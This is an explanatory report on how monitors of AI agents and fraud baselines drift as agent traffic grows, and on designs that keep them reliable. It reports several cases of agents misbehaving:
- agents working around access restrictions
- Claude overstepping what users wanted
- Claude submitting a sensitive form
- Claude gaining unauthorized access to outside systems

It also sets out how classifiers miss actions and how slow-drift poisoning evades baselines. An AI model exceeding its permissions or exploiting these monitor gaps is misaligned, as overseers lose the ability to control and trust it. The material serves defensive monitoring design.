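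Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, meant for cases such as coherent scheming. OpenAI concluded that its agents were sometimes too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways past it before settling on an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI's own instructions had encouraged this behavior, and rewriting them made such cases less common but did not eliminate them.

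A falling number of alerts can mean either that agents are behaving better or that the monitor is missing more. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses on open-ended real traffic.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers before the human response. They are, in order, probes that read a model's activations, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. These layers can go out of date for different reasons. For example, fine-tuning an agent may make a probe stale without affecting a reviewer that reads text.

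Anthropic similarly monitors its internal coding agents after they have acted. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. The monitoring is meant to catch dangerous actions, and Anthropic treats finding out why a model took them as a separate task.

### Written instructions

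Anthropic has published more detail about a monitor that works from written rules. By default, its coding agent Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a language model classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that users can edit: the places they trust, the actions to block and the exceptions to allow. The defaults include more than twenty block rules, such as one against disabling logs. The classifier checks each action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user has authorized.

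The template changes only when Anthropic edits it, but growth in agent activity can lead users to change the parts they control. Suppose a team's agents start using a new storage service and the classifier keeps blocking their uploads, so someone adds the service to the trusted list. After a year of such additions, the list may include places that nobody would have trusted at the start. The team can read and correct the list, though, unlike a moving average.

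Claude Code users have already loosened their settings in manual mode by writing rules that let commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and their use was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

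The classifier's verdict also depends on what the user has said in the session. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence, such as the user's approval of a similar earlier action, as consent. One approval can therefore make the classifier more likely to allow the next action, much as an accepted data point shifts an adaptive baseline.

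### The monitor's own training

A model also learns what agents usually do from its training data, and that baseline stays fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Newer training data probably contain more records of agents at work, including some that worked around a restriction without anyone objecting. A monitor trained on those records might rate such behavior as less unusual. Nobody seems to have measured this, but benchmark tests of AlignmentCheck showed that a new judging model can lower false positives on one set of traces and raise them on another.

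Drift could also arise because the monitor and the agent often come from the same developer. Anthropic reports that flawed training tasks, such as those a model can complete only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. A monitor trained on the same tasks as the agent might be lenient about the same shortcuts. This is conjecture, and Anthropic doesn't report such an effect.

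An update that improves a monitor overall can still make it miss attacks it used to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the auto-mode classifier with simulated harmful actions, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic could find the new misses only because it had results for both versions on the same attacks.

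### Thresholds and false-alarm filters

OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about seven a day. If agents became ten times as active and behaved the same way, there would be nearly 70 a day. The company could hire more reviewers or raise the severity required for an alert. Raising the threshold would lower recall even if the monitor rated each case the same way as before. Nothing in OpenAI's disclosures suggests that it has raised the threshold.

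Filtering out false alarms involves a similar tradeoff. The auto-mode classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real actions) | Real overreach missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 attempts) |
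|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would raise precision from about 1% to 17%, but the classifier would miss 170 of every 1,000 dangerous actions instead of 66. The higher miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

This filter doesn't learn from traffic, so its recall shouldn't keep falling by itself. But growth in traffic gives the developer a reason to keep adjusting it. If traffic grew tenfold, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.04% to keep the number of false alarms constant. A developer who adjusts a filter using recent alarms also needs to know which of them were false.

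### Reviewers' habits

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person reviewed each one. Reviewers sometimes dismissed flawed environments as false positives, so these stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

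Those flags concerned training tasks, not agents' actions, but the case shows that a correct alarm can still be lost in the final review. Anthropic doesn't report how often reviewers made this mistake or whether it became more common as flags increased, so we can't tell whether the reviewers' standards drifted.

A better measurement comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat.

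The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because both figures come from the same artificial setting. But the fall was measured over only hours of work, and security staff who read cases a monitor has flagged may stay more alert than someone approving routine commands.

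Longer-term evidence shows what users approve but not whether they are right to. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users may have become careless or learned which tasks the agent handles well. In Anthropic's August data, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they evidently still read some of what the agent shows them.

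These habits can affect the monitor if a developer treats approval as evidence that an action was acceptable. Some of the 52 test cases for auto mode came from sessions where an employee refused the action. If employees refuse less often, the developer will collect fewer such cases, and some harmful actions will be recorded as approved.

### How well written rules resist drift

One could object that a monitor with written rules is much less exposed to drift than one that learns from traffic. In the mixed-traffic example, growth in agent activity hid a thief who was copying data, but a rule against copying customer data without authorization would apply equally whatever the agents' share of traffic. The tester experiment also supports the objection, since the classifier's block rate stayed flat even after dozens of commands.

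That experiment tested clearly dangerous commands within single sessions. The 52 real cases were harder because the verdict often depended on what the user had meant to allow. Auto mode avoids this question for some actions. It is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Rules like this should resist drift best, because apparent consent can't change the verdict.

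For most actions, though, the right verdict depends on what people want from their agents, which changes over time. If developers come to expect agents to publish finished code without asking, a rule that blocks publishing will produce false alarms, as a frozen baseline does, until someone writes an exception. That exception will also let an agent publish something harmful, unless its wording separates harmful publishing from the kind developers expect. With written rules, then, the volume of agent activity doesn't change a verdict by itself, but people still have to choose whether to update the rules or keep them fixed. They can at least record when and why they made that choice.

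### Which published figures would reveal a fall in recall

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, examines what outsiders can learn from developers' figures. GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published information about monitoring agents after they act. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from the published information.

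GovAI was concerned with how well the monitoring works, not drift, but its reasoning shows which figures could reveal a decline in the monitoring if a company published them repeatedly.

| Figure | Would it reveal a fall in recall? |
|---|---|
| Number of alerts | No, because better-behaved agents would also cause fewer alerts |
| Share of employee-reported cases that the monitor also flagged | Only if the monitor began to miss cases obvious enough for employees to notice |
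| Share of synthetic attacks that the monitor flags | Yes for the monitor, but not for later filters or reviewers |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Yes for the monitor and filters together |
| Share of reviewed synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate | Yes for the reviewers |

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees independently reported. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. GovAI recommends publishing the figures in the last two rows, along with the share of activity monitored and the delay before detection.

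The later steps affect how many attacks the whole system catches. In an invented example, a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive, so the system catches 65%. If someone tightens the filters to pass on only 50%, the system catches 41%, but the published flag rate is still 90%. The changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) similarly clarifies that its red-teaming covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system.

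As GovAI notes, these percentages are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. To show drift, the attacks must also resemble real ones in the same way each time. If a company replaces easy attacks with hard ones, measured recall will fall even if the monitor hasn't changed.

Reports of misbehavior don't fill this gap, because they cover only what the developer found. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish such reports more often. It describes four kinds of unintended action, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. More frequent reports will help outsiders follow what agents do, but the reports would be shorter if the developer's monitor had become more lenient.

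A developer can also look for missed cases by searching old records again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A fourth incident turned up later in transcripts outside that search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

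Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall, since a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. The first stage looked for fixed signs, which don't depend on what agents normally do, while the second relied on a model's judgment.

People can't check that judgment by reading everything. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still doubted how far to trust it. If a developer uses similar models to monitor agents and to search the old records, the monitor and the search may miss the same cases.

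## Designs for keeping a baseline trustworthy

If a monitor and the search that checks it can miss the same cases, an operator needs at least one baseline that doesn't change with the traffic. The simplest is a reference set, a vetted sample of normal activity that the operator keeps unchanged.

### A fixed reference beside the adaptive baseline

An operator can keep a fixed reference alongside an adaptive baseline. The adaptive baseline sets each day's threshold, and the reference shows how far that baseline has moved. The operator can also limit drift by requiring a person's approval before the baseline moves more than a set distance from the reference.

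In the card example, the baseline started at two purchases in the busiest hour, the filter alerted at three times the baseline, and an agent then made eight purchases every day. Suppose the bank lets the baseline rise by at most half, to three. The agent still triggers alerts for six days, and the baseline reaches its limit on the eighth night. The threshold then stays at nine until someone approves a change, so a thief who makes twelve purchases in an hour still triggers an alert. Without the limit, the filter would have stopped alerting on twelve purchases after 18 days.

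*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tests three ways of comparing a model's recent prediction errors with a baseline recorded before a gradual drift. The first detector averages recent errors, with more weight on the newest, and raises an alert if the average stays too far above the baseline for several steps. The second checks whether errors have become more variable, and the third checks for errors larger than 95% or 99% of those in the baseline. When a single step was enough to trigger an alert, the first detector raised many false alarms.

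A fixed reference goes out of date as honest behavior changes, and any harmful behavior that the original vetting missed stays in it. Someone could also alter the reference. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists tampering with monitoring data among the threats to applications built on language models. The reference should therefore be stored where the monitored agents have no write access.

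### A fast baseline and a slow one

In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, Sharif (2026) proposes that monitors of AI agents keep two adaptive baselines, one covering the last 24 hours and the other the last 90 days. The monitors would score new activity against both and treat a large gap between them as a sign of poisoning.

Comparing a fast baseline with a slow one works well against sudden change. If a card's busiest hour jumps from two purchases to eight, the fast baseline reaches eight within a day, while the slow one has barely moved. If an alert fires whenever the two differ by more than half a purchase, the warning lasts about 82 days, compared with six days for the single baseline in the card example.

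Slow change can still get through. Under steady change, an average over a window lags by half the window's length, so the gap between the two baselines equals about 44.5 days of change. An adversary who raises his average pace by one purchase every 90 days keeps the gap at 0.49, just below the limit. After a year he makes about six purchases in the busiest hour, up from the original two, where a fixed reference would have stayed.

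Sharif also proposes that operators sign a record of every change they make to an agent, so that a sudden shift without one would raise an alert. The monitor would also compare each agent with a group of similar agents, which helps if an adversary poisons one agent but not if a new model changes all of them at once. Sharif acknowledges that the framework can't detect an agent that has always been harmful, because that agent's baseline would never shift.

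### Rolling updates or a fixed reference

Amazon Web Services' official guidance, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, advises companies to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent and then update the baseline on a rolling basis. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It lists setting the baseline only once, at deployment, as a common mistake because such a baseline "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

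AWS is right about frozen baselines, but it also expects anomaly detection to catch slow changes, such as a gradual rise in the share of cases that an agent escalates to a person. Rolling updates make slow changes harder to detect. Suppose that share rises steadily from 5% to 10% over 100 days. A baseline that averages the past week lags by 3.5 days, so the current share is never more than about 0.2 percentage points above it. With a 30-day average, the gap is at most 0.75 points. With a fixed baseline from before the rise, the gap reaches the full five points. AWS's product uses machine learning instead of a plain average and may do better, but it has the same problem if it learns that a steady rise is normal.

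AWS's schedule also updates baselines most often for the agents that change most, and a harmful change is easiest to hide in those agents. The guidance doesn't discuss deliberate poisoning.

An operator can follow AWS's advice and still keep a fixed reference. The operator would use the rolling baseline to decide which of today's sessions to flag, and the fixed reference to tell when the rolling baseline needs review. Drift from the reference would lead to one review of the baseline instead of an alert for each session, so the monitor wouldn't flag every day as anomalous.

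### A cap on each source

A cap limits how much of the learning data any one account, agent or provider can supply. Under Kloft and Laskov's limit of ν/(1 − ν), a source that supplies at most 1% of the data can shift the average by no more than about a hundredth of a radius.

The protection weakens if one adversary controls many sources. With ten accounts at 1% each, the adversary can shift the average by a ninth of a radius. Sharif suggests an alert when one keyholder rapidly creates many new agents, but the alert doesn't help if the adversary uses stolen accounts that are years old.

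A cap can also exclude legitimate activity. Muse sent most of the agent requests that HUMAN recorded in October, so a 1% cap on each product would discard nearly all of Muse's activity, and the monitor might keep flagging a legitimate product for months. A cap on each customer avoids this, because Muse's requests come from many customers. No cap can protect a single account's baseline, because one source supplies all its data.

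### Pausing and restoring

An operator can also stop the monitor from learning when false alarms jump, and restore an earlier baseline. This limits poisoning, but as the theory showed, growth in honest agent traffic can trigger these steps repeatedly.

The operator can break this loop by allowing one automatic restoration and sending the next case to a person. But someone has to check at least a sample of alerts to recognize false alarms.

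Slow-drift evasion may cause no jump in false alarms, and the saved baselines may already be poisoned by the time anyone notices. If a company keeps 30 nightly copies and the poisoning began six months ago, every copy includes some of it. Keeping one extra copy a month for a year would leave about six clean ones.

Restoring a baseline doesn't undo harm done in the meantime. Lonkar (2026) makes this point about self-modifying agents in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. Returning an agent to an earlier configuration can't reverse an action it has taken outside the system, such as a payment to a thief.

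### Versions that a person approves

Lonkar's main proposal is a set of tests that an agent's change to its own prompts, memory or tools must pass before it becomes permanent. The operator freezes the proposed version and tests it on fresh data not used to create it. The proposed version must beat the current one by a meaningful margin on at least one goal chosen in advance. It must not fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference version on any protected ability. It must also meet strict requirements, such as limits on permissions, and pass a trial with limited exposure.

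Lonkar wrote these tests for agents, but they would also suit a monitor's baseline. The goal could be fewer false alarms, and the protected ability could be recall. The most important choice is which version to compare each update with. Suppose each monthly update is allowed to lower recall by one percentage point. If the operator compares each version with the previous month's, twelve updates could lower recall by twelve points, whereas comparing each one with a fixed reference version limits the total allowed loss to one point. The reference will eventually need replacing, so Lonkar proposes testing the new one against the old and derives a bound on the total loss across replacements.

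Someone still has to read the results before approving a change. Anthropic's paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as permission prompts accumulated, and a person who approves a new baseline every night may become just as inattentive. Asking for approval monthly, or only when the baseline reaches a limit, would probably get more careful answers. The request should also list the change's drawbacks, including which harmful cases the new baseline would miss.

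### Planted harmful cases

The operator can find those cases by replaying a fixed collection of known harmful sessions through each new baseline. In the mixed-traffic example, milder planted cases would have alerted the operator well before agents reached the 3.5% share of traffic that hid the thief. A planted case at 20 requests a minute would go undetected when agents passed about 0.2% of traffic, and one at 25 when they reached 1.6%.

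Replaying the same cases each time also makes a small collection useful. If a new baseline flags all 59 cases in a representative sample of those the old one flagged, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. Hoeffding's inequality, the general-purpose bound in Lonkar's theory, ignores how rarely the two versions disagree, so it would require about 2,400 cases to rule out a five-point loss, even if both versions scored the same on all of them.

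The operator must keep planted cases out of the learning data, or the test will poison the baseline. These cases cover only attacks that someone has thought of. The operator should count new attacks separately, so that harder cases can't cause a fall in recall on the original set.

### Separate baselines for people and agents

Separate baselines for people and agents keep agents' activity from raising the limit for people. In the mixed-traffic example, the limit would stay at 19 requests a minute for people and would be 55 for agents. A thief who makes 30 requests a minute on a person's account would exceed the limit for people, however many agents use the site.

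Separate baselines would also help honest agents. According to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, agent transactions often trigger the patterns that older fraud systems block. But separate baselines also give a thief a reason to pose as an agent, because the site will then tolerate 55 requests a minute. The higher limit should therefore apply only to agents whose identity the site can check. Other automated traffic needs its own group, with fixed limits instead of a baseline that adjusts to the traffic it receives.

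### Signed requests under Web Bot Auth

Bots have traditionally identified themselves by a name in each request, which anyone can copy, or by their network address, which other customers of the same cloud provider may share. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

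1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. For each request, the agent signs the name of the site it is visiting, the address of its public key, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The site fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and uses it to check the signature.

The result is "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". "Unverified" means that the site couldn't get enough information to decide, for example because it couldn't reach the key's address.

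A verified signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. Someone who copies a signed request may be able to reuse its signature. If the signature covers only the site's name, it works for any page or action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can stop publishing the key, but each site keeps accepting it until that site refreshes its copy.

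For a behavioral monitor, the main benefit is continuity. The provider can change its keys while keeping the same address, so a site can maintain one baseline per address. However, that baseline covers a whole product rather than one customer's agent, and it will shift if the provider changes the underlying model. A provider with a bad record can also switch to a new address, so new addresses shouldn't start with generous limits.

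Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues note that malicious operators can decline to identify themselves. SEON, which sells fraud detection, argues in *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer* that an agent claiming to act for ChatGPT gives itself away if its signature is missing or forged. A missing signature gives the agent away only if the site knows that ChatGPT's agents always sign. Meunier and Major write that, in general, an unsigned request reveals nothing about whether the sender is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. Nearly all legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's data lacked a verified identity, so unknown automation may be a much larger group than signed agents.

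### What payment schemes add

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that under Visa's scheme, shops or their network providers check each signature against a registry of agents that Visa has approved. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* adds that further signatures can help a shop recognize the customer and take payment.

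Cloudflare can check agents' requests for a shop. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes seven checks that Cloudflare runs on each request, two of which go beyond basic Web Bot Auth. The agent must include a number that it uses only once, so Cloudflare can reject a copied request. The agent must also state whether it is browsing or paying, which would let a shop keep a separate baseline for each activity.

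Lohe and Allen also describe a planned option that would let registered agents past a site's other bot protection. This would spare honest agents false alarms, but an attacker who hijacked a registered agent would get past the protection too. A shop that uses this option should keep monitoring registered agents after it lets them in.

SEON points out that a valid agent acting for a fraudster, or with a stolen identity, passes these checks too. SEON sells customer identity checks, so it has a commercial reason to stress this, but Meunier and Major have no such reason and describe the same limit. SEON recommends looking at evidence that stays the same when an agent acts for the customer, such as the age of the customer's email address and any earlier fraud linked to it.

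The schemes are growing. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa has nearly 50 AI partners in production and expects that number to double in the coming months. Coverage is still divided between networks, because Visa applied its first specifications only to its own network. But Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents.

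### Limits that need no learned normal

A permission limit sets what an agent may do, regardless of what agents usually do. If a customer lets her agent spend up to $150 a week on groceries at one shop, an order for $160 fails even if most agents place such orders. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* advises shops to test that their systems record what a customer wants, enforce the limits on a purchase, reject requests outside those limits and cap the number of requests.

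Limits also stop slow drift at a known point. Suppose a dishonest seller raises the price of an $80 item by 2% a week. A baseline that updates may accept every increase, but a $100 limit blocks the twelfth one, so the customer never overpays by more than $20.

The weakness of this design is that a hijacked agent can still do harm within the limit, such as wasting $150 a week on unwanted groceries. Tighter limits reduce this loss but block more legitimate purchases. Customers who tire of refusals may then raise the limits, much as many Claude Code users loosened their permission rules.

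### Which remedies have faced gradual change

Most of these remedies rest on theory or on tests of a single change.

| Remedy | Evidence under gradual change |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Tested on a model's prediction errors in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* |
| Fast and slow baselines | Proposed by Sharif, with no reported test |
| Cap on each source | Kloft and Laskov's trials limited an attacker's share of the traffic, but honest traffic didn't change |
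| Pause and restore | A proof by Kloft and Laskov, also with unchanging honest traffic |
| Approved versions | Theory and a simulation by Lonkar, about updates to agents and not to monitors |
| Planted cases | Used by Anthropic to compare a classifier before and after one update |
| Separate baselines | None, though laboratory detectors can tell people from agents |
| Signed requests | None on baselines, though the technology is in use |
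| Permission limits | None over months, though Anthropic's rule-based classifier held steady within sessions |

Nobody appears to have tested these remedies in combination either, but a worked example can at least show how they would fit together and what drawbacks they might have.

### A shop whose agent share rises from 1% to 20%

A hypothetical online shop has 10,000 sessions a day. As before, people average 10 requests a minute and agents average 40. Half of the agents sign their requests. The shop's bot detector recognizes 90% of the unsigned agents and counts the other 10% as people. Staff need five minutes to check each alert.

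The shop keeps one adaptive baseline for people and another for signed agents. Unsigned agents that it recognizes may browse, but the customer has to confirm any purchase. The threshold for people starts at 19 requests a minute and can't rise above 21 without approval. Every night the shop replays planted sessions at 20 and 30 requests a minute against the baseline for people.

| Agents' share | Agents counted as people, per day | Threshold for people | Control that acts | False alarms per day, people's baseline | Staff time per day |
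|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 19.2 | Permission limits | 15 | 1.3 hours |
| 5% | 25 | 20.2 | Planted case | 28 | 2.3 hours |
| 10% | 50 | 21 (held) | Limit on drift from the reference | 51 | 4.3 hours |
| 20%, with a retrained bot detector | 10 | 19.6 | Pause on learning for signed agents | 16 | 1.3 hours |

At 1%, the shop gets only 50 signed sessions a day, too few for a reliable baseline. Han and colleagues' procedure requires 437 labeled sessions, which take nine days to collect and 36 hours of staff time to check. Until that is done, spending limits are the main control on signed agents. Capping each customer at 1% of signed sessions would allow only half a session a day, so the shop applies the cap to a month of data, which allows 15.

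When agents reach 5%, the monitor misses the planted session at 20 requests but still flags the one at 30, so the shop has time to investigate. Of the day's 28 false alarms, 25 are agents that the bot detector counted as people.

When agents reach 10% of traffic, the threshold for people would rise to 21.4, but the limit holds it at 21 and a manager receives a request to approve the higher value. She refuses because the false alarms show that the bot detector is at fault. Staff retrain it on the agent sessions they have identified. If the detector then recognizes 99% of unsigned agents, only ten a day get into the people's baseline when agents reach 20% of traffic, compared with 100 without retraining.

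Suppose the signed agents all come from one provider, whose new model makes 50 requests a minute instead of 40. Their baseline still has a threshold of 55, so the monitor flags 16% of their sessions, or 159 a day, which would take 13 hours to check. Learning also pauses, because the shop's rule stops it when the monitor flags more than 5% of a group. Restoring an older baseline would not help, because it would also be based on 40 requests a minute. The 24-hour average has risen by ten requests and the 90-day average by only 0.1, which shows that the change happened within a day and suggests a new release.

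Staff check 299 random signed sessions, which takes 25 hours. They find nothing harmful, so the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the signed sessions are harmful. A replay shows that under a new baseline with a threshold of 65, the monitor will no longer flag a planted hijacked agent that makes 60 requests a minute. The manager accepts this loss because the spending limits still apply, and she approves the new baseline.

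Customers also have to do some of the extra work. If one in ten recognized unsigned agents tries to buy something, four or five customers a day have to confirm a purchase when agents make up 1% of traffic, and 99 a day when agents make up 20%.

The alternatives look worse at 20%. A single adaptive baseline for all visitors would raise only about seven false alarms a day, but it would have stopped catching the 30-request thief long before that point. A baseline frozen on human behavior would still catch him, but it would raise about 2,010 false alarms a day, which would take 168 hours to check.

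The combined design still misses a thief who gives a stolen card to a signed agent. The agent shops at a normal pace, its signature is valid, and its orders stay within limits the thief set. The shop may learn of the theft only weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the payment.
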